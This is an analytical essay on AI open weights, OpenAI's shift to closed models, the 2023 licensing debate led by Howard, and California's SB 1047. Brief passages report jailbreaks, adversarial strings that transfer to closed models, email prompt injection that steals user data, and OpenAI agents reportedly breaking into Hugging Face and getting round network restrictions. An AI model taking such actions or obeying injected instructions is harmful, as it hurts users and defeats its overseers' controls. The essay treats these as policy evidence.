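Later experience has exposed two limits of his analysis. He wrote mostly about code and ideas, but a developer that publishes weights also gives away the result of an expensive training run. Recipients get a capable system without the hardware needed to train one, although they still depend on somebody to train its successor. Secrecy also has not reliably given the leading developers time for caution, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed and still race one another.

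### The retreat

OpenAI changed its stated aim before it changed its practice. In its 2015 announcement, it wrote of distributing AI itself. On an early mission page, from when it had a full-time staff of 60, it promised instead to distribute AGI's "benefits" as widely and evenly as possible, which a company can do while keeping its models closed.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing English, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use the model for spam and fake news. It published larger versions in stages and released the whole model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Opponents of oversight can reasonably cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. But the delay did little harm, and it gave researchers time to look for problems before a release that nobody could undo.

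In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, which capped investors' returns and was controlled by the non-profit. It offered its next model, GPT-3, only through a controlled service in 2020. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld even the model's size, citing both competition and safety. In August 2025 it released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Two days later it launched GPT-5, which was stronger and closed. OpenAI was sharing models that were no longer at the frontier, so Sutskever's 2016 rule still described its practice fairly well.

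The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so its directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as the shareholders' interests. The non-profit kept the power to appoint the corporation's board and held about a quarter of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. In his complaint, he called the company a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (quoted in Fortune, *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business*, 2024). OpenAI responded by publishing Sutskever's email and Musk's assent to it. In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, declined to immediately block the company's conversion. According to Fortune (2025), she thought the decisive question was whether Musk's early donations had created a charitable trust that bound OpenAI to its original purpose.

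No court has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promises. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict form, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

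Competition law is now the main issue. Musk and his AI company xAI also claim that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by discouraging investors from funding them and making exclusive deals for technology and computing power. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal analysis covering the case into August, reports that Rogers doubted these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI. She let the arguments continue and appointed a mediator. Musk had not yet filed a notice of appeal because he was waiting for her to issue a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. His companies have a second competition suit in Texas over the use of ChatGPT on iPhones. Apple has settled, and Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) gives 15 March 2027 as the date of OpenAI's jury trial. In Yandle's terms, Musk is both Baptist and bootlegger, since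 he accuses OpenAI of betraying the public and owns one of its competitors.

### Altman on liberty

Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured licensing the most capable models. By August 2026 he sounded much more like the opponents of oversight. News Anyway reports that he said on the podcast *Relentless* that it would be "very, very bad" for a single company or government to control AI, and that the current fight was between "AI authoritarianism or liberty". He also claimed that every time humanity had traded liberty for safety, the result had been "a long-term net loss". That claim is too sweeping, because air-traffic control and food-hygiene laws also limit liberty for the sake of safety, and few people want to abolish them.

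News Anyway objects that Altman runs one of the few companies able to build frontier models and keeps those models proprietary. He could reply that OpenAI sells its service to almost anyone, has published gpt-oss, and signed an industry letter that summer against restricting open weights. But when he says that OpenAI will put AI "in the hands of people", he mostly means access to a closed model, which gives customers a useful tool but little power over the company. Altman may well be sincere, but Brockman and Sutskever did not think Musk's sincerity was a good enough reason to give him control in 2017, and the same reasoning applies to Altman.

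### How concentration arises without regulation

In 2015 universities were still among the leaders in AI. Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* named MIT and Stanford alongside Google and Facebook. In emails that OpenAI published, Sutskever explained why that was about to change. A large cluster had once let Google run more experiments than a university could, which he considered a small advantage. By 2017 engineers had learned to make hundreds of processors work on a single experiment, so a large cluster could run an experiment a hundred times bigger in about the same time. As a result, the smallest cluster that could compete grew by a factor of 10 to 100.

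OpenAI's costs rose quickly. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to increase its supply of graphics processors, the chips that train AI, from 600 to 5,000. He put the cost at up to $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million to run it for a year, and guessed that one Google team already had about 100,000 processors. He thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might eventually be enough for AGI. In December 2018 Musk told the founders that even several hundred million dollars would not keep them relevant and that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres, both to train AI and to serve customers.

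Training is a fixed cost, because a developer pays for it once however many customers it has. A company with hundreds of millions of users can spread the cost across them and use the revenue to train the next model. A newcomer has to find the money before its first sale, and it also has to find chips. Nvidia designs most of them, one Taiwanese manufacturer makes nearly all the advanced ones, and the biggest buyers can reserve supplies far ahead. Large companies also have better data, since they can pay publishers for archives and learn from their users where a model fails.

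AI research done by AI could widen the gap further. Months before selling its newest model, a developer can use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. If this greatly speeds up research, the leader could pull ahead of even other rich laboratories. The size of the effect is uncertain, but this is the most likely way for several strong competitors to be reduced to one.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety, discusses the same trend in *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay he wrote after a conversation with Altman. Hobbyists in the 1970s could hope to take computing away from IBM because machines were becoming small and cheap. AI systems are instead becoming larger and more expensive. Under the scaling laws, which researchers found by measuring how models improve with more computing power and data, developers get a more intelligent system by spending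 more on it. Barak worries that concentration of power, in a few organisations or in the AI itself, may be the "default path".

He denies that it is inevitable and rejects the view that safety requires leaving advanced AI to the government and a few laboratories. He notes that there were Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, but that Americans later decided the hunt for them had sacrificed too much freedom. He wants people, institutions and legislators to build the distribution of power into AI from the start, and he doubts that centralised means can lead to a decentralised future. OpenAI's history supports that doubt. His essay is less helpful on how to distribute power, and the American checks and balances he admires depend on courts and legislatures with real authority over the powerful.

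Some forces work against concentration. Researchers change employers and take their ideas with them, and matching last year's best model costs much less than building it did. Open-weight developers, which included Meta until it changed its policy, save everyone else the cost of training. In 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant at zero, but four years later ChatGPT caught Google unprepared. Musk then founded xAI in 2023 and soon had a competitive model. Leaders can lose their position, but Musk's example is not very reassuring because he was the richest man in the world.

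This history counts heavily against the claim that regulation is the main cause of concentration. No country required a license to develop AI when OpenAI took on investors and closed its models. The company changed its structure because of the cost of computing, and it gave both safety and commercial reasons for its secrecy. Step 2 holds only as the weaker claim that strict oversight would further reduce the number of developers. Mandatory tests would probably change little for a company that already spends billions, unless the authority was slow or refused permission. A ban on publishing weights would matter far more, because published weights are the main way universities and small firms get a strong model without paying to train one.

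Opponents of oversight who fear concentration therefore have a better case against restrictions on release than against duties on the largest developers. They also need an answer to the concentration the market produces by itself. Competition law and publicly funded computing could help, but both require the state to do more, which many libertarians would be reluctant to accept.

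## The 2023 licensing proposals and the open-source reply

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could revoke the licence of a developer that failed to meet safety standards. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control. He said the rules should not slow down small companies or open-source developers. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

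### What a licence would involve

Altman gave few details. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) described how such a system might work. Its 24 contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and they did not all endorse every claim. The paper dealt with models that could seriously threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. It gave three reasons why industry-specific rules would not be enough.

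First, developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Its average error falls smoothly as they use more computing power, but some skills, such as unscrambling words, can appear suddenly (some researchers dispute how suddenly). Users also discover abilities the developer missed. They found, for instance, that language models solve problems much better when told to reason step by step. A company could therefore release a model with a dangerous capability without knowing it.

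Second, a developer that knows about a danger may still be unable to contain it, because users keep finding ways around a model's refusals. An attacker can also get an AI assistant to send him its user's private data by hiding instructions in an email the assistant reads.

Third, models spread. Training one of the best models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running it cost very little, which meant that far more people could misuse such a model than could build one. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them online. The next month a Stanford team spent less than $600 building an imitation of ChatGPT through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Later research suggested that such copies do not match the original's abilities.

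Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers were building, and some way of enforcing both. Developers would test each model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, and repeat the tests after release. The results would decide how they could release it:

- If a model posed no severe risk, these rules would not restrict it at all.
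- If the tests left real doubt, the developer would monitor the model for perhaps a year and keep its weights away from high-risk parties.
- If some uses were dangerous and others safe, the developer would add safeguards, such as checking customers' identities.
- If no safeguard could contain a severe risk, the developer would not release the model and would consider deleting it.

For enforcement, they considered voluntary certification, fines, and requiring a licence to release or even train a model. They compared licensing to the rules for aircraft and medicines, and thought it justified only for the riskiest AI and possibly too burdensome for the models of 2023. They suggested exempting any model trained with fewer than about 10²⁶ operations (FLOP), a threshold that probably no model had yet reached.

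This plan was more cautious than many of its opponents described. Other supporters of licensing were blunter about open weights. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, wanted the government to be able to say that models above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world".

### Howard's argument

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning for free, had read the paper in draft. He replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing could create the disaster it was supposed to prevent.

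He set aside the possibility that AI's abilities will soon level off. In that case, he thought, licensing would be unnecessary and might hand a valuable market to a few firms, but "we can live with it". His argument is about the other possibility, in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can build a computer that cannot be used to send a blackmail threat.
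2. A rule that demands safety must therefore keep people away from the model itself and offer them only a narrow service, such as ChatGPT.
3. Those who have the full model gain a great advantage over everyone else. They can retrain it for any purpose, study and change its weights, and use it to build better models, which increases their lead.
4. Everyone who wants wealth or power will then try to get a full model. Rich companies and governments will train their own, while others will use bribery, blackmail or theft.
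5. The licensing board will decide who may build the most powerful technology on earth. It could become "the most powerful group in the world", and ambitious people will try to control it.
6. Such large differences in power have historically ended in violence or in the subjection of whole societies.

He argued that the Enlightenment made people safer because societies trusted them with education and the vote, which had previously been reserved for an elite. He thought licensing would reverse that choice, hence the "Dislightenment" of his title. He also expected licensing to fail at its own goal, because volunteers could link their home computers over the internet and train a model together. A government would have to monitor every computer to stop them.

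### Does safety require a guarantee?

The first premise is true, but the second does not follow from it. Regulators rarely demand a guarantee. They approve medicines that will kill a few patients and require brakes on cars although people still crash. Howard could fairly point out that the paper promises too much when it describes government involvement as a way to "ensure" that frontier models serve the public interest. But its proposals would only make severe harm less likely, and developers could still publish the weights of any model that passed the tests.

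His inference does hold for models that fail the tests. Safeguards do not reliably survive the publication of weights, so a company could only offer those models as a restricted service or not release them, and its own staff would still have the full version. How much power licensing concentrates therefore depends on how many models fail and who sets the tests.

The third premise also conflicts with the fourth. Under the third, a few insiders will have the full model and everyone else will be weak. Under the fourth, hundreds of companies can afford to train one, and thieves share copies for free. Howard even counts anyone who downloads stolen weights from a criminal website among the "haves". If so many people get the model, licensing has not created a small ruling class, though it has failed to keep the model from criminals. He could reply that licensing would still favour the rich and the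 unscrupulous over the law-abiding. That is a serious objection, but a different one from his warning about a handful of companies.

Rising costs have also made his list of competitors less plausible, since he put the cost of a leading model at only about $100 million. His point about home computers has the same weakness as Thierer's. By 2025, groups had trained models across computers linked by the internet, but with a tiny fraction of the computing power used for the leading ones. A regulator could therefore monitor large data centres and chip sales, which would be intrusive, without monitoring every home.

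The fifth premise holds up best. A board with power over the most valuable technology in the world would attract people who wanted to misuse that power. Anderljung and colleagues warn that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse it, and that the regulator could fall under industry's influence. They suggest hiring independent experts, making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry, and subsidising small firms' compliance. These measures would help against ordinary regulatory capture but offer little against a government determined to abuse the system. Anderljung and colleagues mostly ask what checks would be needed.

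### Is a model harmless until someone uses it?

Howard gave another reason for the law to apply to the use of models rather than their development. He argued that a model is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers and can do no harm until someone connects it to something, so "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity".

His own fourth premise counts against this. If criminals and foreign governments will try hard to steal a powerful model, training one without good security endangers other people before anyone has used it. Anderljung and colleagues made the same point about theft, and added that developers often use a model internally and let contractors test it long before they sell it.

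Later events have weakened his claim further. OpenAI has reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. It has also reported that another agent got around network restrictions during training that September. Howard could answer that training and testing an agent count as uses, since somebody had connected it to tools and a network. But then a rule on use would have to apply inside the laboratory before release, and it would closely resemble the regulation of development he opposes.

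Such a rule might even serve his purpose, because he fears the people inside a company who have the full model while everyone else has only the service. A law that covers only products sold to the public does not cover those insiders' use of the model.

### Regulating use and disclosure

Instead of licensing, Howard would regulate high-risk applications, such as AI in medicine, and hold people liable for the harm they do. He would make companies disclose how they built a model and what data they used, much as food manufacturers print nutrition labels. Anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. Some connections would also require a safety check beforehand, so he accepts advance approval where the danger is specific.

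He would also secure the things an attacker needs. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, he would secure the printers, which he admits would be a big job, though smaller than controlling all the world's computers. Anderljung and colleagues also want companies that make DNA to screen their orders, so the two sides could have worked together on this in 2023 without settling their disagreement over licences.

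The plan works well for hospitals, banks and other organisations that have something to lose. Like liability in general, it does little to deter someone who does not expect to survive his own attack. Howard argues that AI can help to find every weak point, because AI cannot exploit a danger it cannot identify. But finding a weak point is quicker than fixing it, and an attacker needs only one printer that the defenders have failed to secure.

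The disagreement would narrow if training became cheap. Anderljung and colleagues concede that their proposal depends partly on frontier models staying expensive. If millions of people could make one, they say, governments might do better to regulate use and defend against attacks.

### The replies to Howard

Howard wrote in a footnote that he had not seen the problem of unequal access "mentioned or addressed anywhere". Cullen O'Keefe, a lead author of the licensing paper who then worked at OpenAI, objected in a later online discussion, pointing out that the paper acknowledged each of Howard's main points and that he and several co-authors had already published work on the danger of concentrated power. Bostrom had also examined it in 2017. But O'Keefe accepted that the paper should have said more about centralisation, and thought Howard's essay had done good by making people consider the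 trade-off.

He was right about the footnote, but the paper has only one short paragraph on centralisation, near the end. It recommends wide access to low-risk systems and action against abuses of market dominance. Howard complained about this kind of access because the powerful systems would stay with the licensed companies.

O'Keefe also described a seminar where he and a colleague asked Howard whether it would still be good to publish an AI system that turned out to be more like an atomic bomb than like the vote. Howard answered that AI is not like an atomic bomb. O'Keefe did not object to that as an opinion, but it did not address what the right policy would be if Howard were wrong. Supporters of licensing face a similar question about what happens if the authority passes to someone who wants to use it to rule.

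In November, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) gave a fuller answer in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They agreed that sharing had done more good than harm so far and did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to publish. But they expected that some future models would be, at least until society had better defences.

Howard, like Raymond, had argued that openness helps defenders, but Seger and colleagues explain why this may not carry over from software to AI. Attackers often find software faults anyway, so publication gives them little new information, and the fix is usually quick, complete and easy to distribute. Faults in a model take much longer to study and often have no simple fix. Publishing a model also lets attackers retrain it for their own purposes. Users could remove the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting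 one line of code. Researchers used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Attackers would not need much money either. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but that anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour.

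They also questioned whether publishing weights distributes power as widely as its supporters say. Publication helps many more people adapt and use AI, and leaves them with more of the profit. It does much less to give the public a say in how companies develop AI or how governments regulate it. The original developer can even gain influence, because outsiders improve its model for free and learn its tools, which makes them convenient to hire. Seger and colleagues note that unelected private companies usually decide whether to publish a model.

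This rightly corrects the claim that open weights make AI democratic, but it doesn't defeat Howard's case. Someone who runs a model on his own computer has no vote on the next one, but he can keep using the one he has if the developer raises its prices or the government tells it to cut him off. Seger and colleagues recommend alternatives, including staged release, special access for researchers, and citizens' assemblies to advise on important decisions, but these do not give him this security. Most of them depend on a company's goodwill, and Seger and colleagues admit that developers may favour researchers who serve their interests.

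### Allies with different reasons

Several other people attacked licensing in 2023, and their reasons often conflicted with Howard's. The investor Marc Andreessen does not accept that AI could endanger humanity. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he called the fear that AI will decide to kill everyone a "category error", arguing that a machine is not alive and has no goals of its own. He used Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers to attack the campaign for licensing. He wanted large companies to build AI as fast as they could, as long as the government did not protect them from start-ups and open-source developers. Howard feared the largest companies' growing lead even without regulation, and thought regulation would widen it.

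In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cost lives and that these preventable deaths were "a form of murder". He was right that delay can kill, but by the same reasoning every drug trial would be wrong. His argument also leaves out the people an AI accident might kill.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that began in 2022. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted under the name Beff Jezos, and Andreessen listed that account among the "patron saints" of his manifesto. Verdon argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours systems that capture and use energy well. He counts life and markets as examples, sees more intelligence as the next stage, and thinks people should speed it up. Even if the physics were sound, it wouldn't follow that we should want what is likely to spread. The movement opposes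 central control of AI, as Howard does, but its founders professed no special loyalty to biological life, so someone who wants ordinary people to keep their power has little reason to trust its philosophy.

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, made a more conventional case to a Senate forum in December. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he repeated Raymond's argument about public inspection and added that licensing would entrench large companies and that over-regulation would let China overtake America. His most convincing argument was that universities could not take part in research on large models without open ones.

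Casado's claim about inspection rested on a serious error. Critics had objected that nobody could explain how AI models reach their answers, and he replied that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem". But a month earlier, Seger and colleagues had reported that the available methods were too immature to use on the largest models, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues still described the inner workings of models as poorly understood. Casado's argument about China is also incomplete, because Chinese developers can download an open American model as easily as American universities can.

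His firm also had money at stake. It led a large investment in Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, the same month. Opponents of licensing include bootleggers in Yandle's sense too, and his argument gives as much reason to be suspicious of them as of Altman.

The technology writer Daniel Jeffries was angrier. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, he recalls that Microsoft's leaders once called the open-source system Linux a "cancer", and that it now runs much of Microsoft's own cloud business. He refuses to debate people who expect AI to cause human extinction, which will not persuade anyone undecided. His best point is that an agency that deserves to be trusted with power today may not deserve it under its next director, because the people in an organisation change. He gives the example of Equifax, a credit bureau that leaked the personal data of about half of all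 Americans and still kept its position.

A blogger known as 1a3orn accepted that AI might cause human extinction and argued that regulation could make this more likely. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023) consists of four short stories:

- A safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager orders her to fix its trouble in recognising tattooed faces, because an outdated law requires that.
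- A regulator refuses computing power to a team studying how models work, while it approves requests from large laboratories and arms companies that know how to fill in the forms.
- The United States bans most AI research, and within four years other countries have caught up, with less interest in safety.
- A law forbids powerful open models, and the licensed companies grow so rich from their monopoly that they soon dictate policy to the government.

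Each story describes a way that agencies do sometimes fail, but the stories are not evidence, and 1a3orn does not expect all of them to come true, since some rule out others. The first is perhaps the most troubling for supporters of licensing, because a company has a limited number of safety researchers and the law determines what they work on. In a related discussion, *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, a participant predicted that companies would present a dangerous new model as a small update to avoid certifying it again, much as Boeing had done with the 737 MAX.

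The usual reply is that poor regulation is still better than none. A commenter on the later essay *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, for example, argued that a world without regulation is even more likely to end in catastrophe. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who shares the concern about extinction, answered that supporters of regulation had not thought much about how regulatory capture might increase the risk. The claim that poor regulation is better than none assumes what it needs to show, because a bad rule can be worse than no rule if it takes people away from useful safety work or gives more money to the companies taking the greatest risks.

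In *My techno-optimism* (November 2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, agreed with Andreessen that most technology has done great good. But he thought superintelligence might kill everyone and deserved special caution, and he was equally worried about putting it under one authority. In informal polls he ran on Twitter, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay of advanced AI to a monopoly over it by one group.

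Buterin called his answer defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. He argued that inventors should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as better vaccines, air filters that stop infections, and software that programmers can prove to be secure. He observed that places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland, have often been able to govern themselves without a powerful central state. Howard expected wide access to AI to favour defenders, whereas Buterin thought people had to improve the offence-defence balance, preferably before attackers got stronger tools. His view is a more careful version of step 4 of the opponents' argument, but it works only if the defences arrive in time.

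Buterin himself was not sure they would. In January 2025 he wrote that he would first try making people liable for the harm their AI does. In case that proved too weak, he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI computers would contain a chip that let them run only if three international bodies renewed their approval every week. The approval would cover every such machine or none, so the three bodies could stop everybody but could not favour one company over another. The plan would need the kind of control over hardware that libertarians dread, but nobody could use it to choose who gets to build the most powerful AI, a danger Howard saw in a licensing board.

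## California's SB 1047 and the question of who gains from regulation

Congress passed no licensing law after Altman's testimony. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, proposed a milder law for California, Senate Bill 1047. It would have let a company train and release a powerful model without permission, but required the company to take reasonable care to prevent a disaster and allowed the state to sue if it did not. The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Opponents said the bill would give the largest companies control of AI, but most of those companies also opposed it.

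### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, or training it further on new data, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but only the legislature could change the dollar thresholds, except for inflation adjustments.

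These limits were high for 2024. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power specified in the first limit.

Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions
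- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if a person who did the same would be guilty of a serious enough crime
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This is close to the marginal-risk test that open-source advocates ask for. The committee had pointed out a weakness in an earlier version of the exception, since the information online might itself have come from another advanced AI.

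Under the bill, before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, make sure the developer could shut it down, and write a safety plan that said how it would be tested for critical harm. The developer had to publish the plan, with trade secrets and sensitive details removed. Before releasing the model, it had to carry out the tests, keep records that would let someone else repeat them, and add safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor every year. It had to report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

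The same tests and prohibition applied to a company that used a model internally for anything beyond training, testing or legal compliance. The bill therefore covered some of the insiders Howard was most worried about.

The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the breach caused death, injury or damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could be fined up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a later breach. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. The state could also seek damages and court orders. A court would judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care by considering how good its safety plan was, whether it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar companies.

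### A start-up that fine-tunes an open model

Suppose a start-up downloads the weights of a covered model and fine-tunes it to draft contracts. Suppose also that computing costs $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, the price at which the bill's compute and cost thresholds for a new model coincide.

If the start-up spends $2 million, it uses 2 × 10²⁴ operations. This is below both limits for fine-tuning, so the start-up has none of the duties above. The original developer's safety plan must explain how its tests assess the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

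If the start-up spends $40 million, it uses 4 × 10²⁵ operations and passes both limits. It then becomes the developer of a new covered model and has to write its own safety plan, hire its own auditor and answer to the Attorney General.

The original developer also had to take reasonable care that "covered model derivatives" did not cause critical harm. In the final text, a copy fine-tuned below the computing limit is a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a copy that a start-up fine-tuned for $2 million. The June version had no cost condition here. Legislators probably added it to spare small companies and did not intend the gap, since cheap changes can be dangerous too. Removing a model's refusals, for example, costs far less than $10 million.

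### Answering for what strangers do

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, told the committee that developers could face liability for "downstream uses over which they have no control". The Chamber wanted the law to punish users who meant to do harm.

The committee's staff took part of this objection seriously. They compared the bill's fine-tuning limit, which was nearly a third of the computing power in the limit for a new model, with what was known about GPT-4. According to leaked figures, which the staff thought roughly right, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. OpenAI also said that its models began to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's reported training data. Someone else could therefore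 change a model a great deal while staying far below the limit at which they would become responsible for it. The staff doubted that the original developer could guarantee the model's safety after any amount of fine-tuning below that limit.

The final bill required developers to take reasonable care, a lower standard than guaranteeing safety. A developer that had honestly tested what happens when someone removes its model's safeguards, and had found no serious danger, would have had a good defence. The shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, whereas earlier drafts had led programmers to fear that every model they downloaded would contain an off switch.

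The prohibition on release was a greater obstacle to open weights. A developer that publishes weights can't rely on refusals, monitoring or cutting off customers, as the seller of a closed model can. The bill might therefore have let a company sell access to a model that could materially help someone make a biological weapon, but not publish its weights. The company also couldn't have shifted liability to people who downloaded the model, because the bill voided any contract that did so in exchange for access.

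Supporters of strict oversight would say that the law ought to work this way, but it could also affect people who had no duties under the bill. A university or a small firm would have been exempt, but the strong model it relied on came from a large company that gave the weights away. That company earns nothing from each download, so even a modest legal risk might persuade it to stop. CalMatters (2024) reports that opponents expected this to happen, and exempting small developers does not answer their objection. A policy manager at Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, told the Los Angeles Times that the company was worried "particularly on open source innovation" (*This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024).

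Nobody can say how many releases SB 1047 would have prevented. The bill never became law, but Meta later changed its policy on openness anyway, so legal risk is only one factor in whether a company releases its model weights.

### The amendments and the veto

The bill changed considerably in the legislature. The June version would have required developers, starting in 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. That would have come close to licensing by private firms. The final bill kept the audits but dropped the certificate.

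In August Wiener removed a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, along with the criminal penalty for lying to it. He also replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care. A nine-member board would still have had to approve changes to the computing limits. One seat was for the open-source community and another for the AI industry, and no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

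Many of these changes came from Anthropic, a developer of closed models. In July it had offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) placed the new text about halfway between the original and its own proposals. It wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It liked the requirement that companies publish a safety plan and be honest about it, since nothing then stopped them from making misleading claims about their tests. It still worried that the Attorney General could seek a court order before any harm had occurred. It also blamed the bill's supporters for realising very late how much opposition a burdensome rule would create.

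Other critics were not satisfied. The coalition told legislators in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI said that the changes might appease a couple of leading companies but did little for universities and open-source developers. He was partly wrong, because the $10 million condition and the weaker standard of care helped both groups. But the prohibition on release remained, so large developers might still stop sharing their models.

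Newsom gave different reasons for his veto on 29 September. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He added that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, so a large model would face strict standards even for "the most basic functions". He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he was willing to consider a law for California alone, but he wanted it to be based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

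Newsom's first criticism is sound, because computing power is only a rough guide to danger. It also runs counter to the open-source campaign, since a law that covered small dangerous models would burden the small developers whom SB 1047 deliberately left alone. Newsom did not mention concentration of power, and nothing in his message suggests that he vetoed the bill to protect open weights.

### Testing the capture charge

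Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), led the attack on the bill as a gift to large companies. In a discussion published by the firm, its partner Anjney Midha called the bill a "regressive tax" and "blatant regulatory capture". He argued that big companies with many lawyers and lobbyists would shape the definitions to suit themselves, while start-ups and academics would have no say. In a letter to Wiener, a16z also argued that the bill would weaken America's lead in technology. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) also warned California's Assembly Speaker that the bill could entrench the dominance of large firms, and that the few companies it regulated might influence the rules.

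Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that no Big Tech company publicly supported SB 1047, whereas the simplest form of the charge implies that the large developers would have wanted it. All the major developers either lobbied against the bill directly or belonged to trade groups that did, though a member does not necessarily share every position its group takes. OpenAI (2024) headed its letter to Wiener "OPPOSE" and said it favoured federal regulation.

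The table also draws on *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener; *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*, a news explainer; and TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

| Who | Position | Interest or stated reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Preferred federal rules | OpenAI |
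| Google | Opposed unless amended | Develops frontier models | Transformer |
| Meta | Critical | Publishes the weights of Llama | Los Angeles Times |
| Anthropic | Qualified support after amendments | Already had a similar safety policy | Anthropic |
| Elon Musk | Supported | Runs xAI, but has long called for regulation | *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Invests in start-ups, and owns part of OpenAI | Transformer |
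| Y Combinator | Opposed | Funds start-ups, and owns part of OpenAI | Transformer |
| Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face | Critical | His company hosts open models | TechRepublic |
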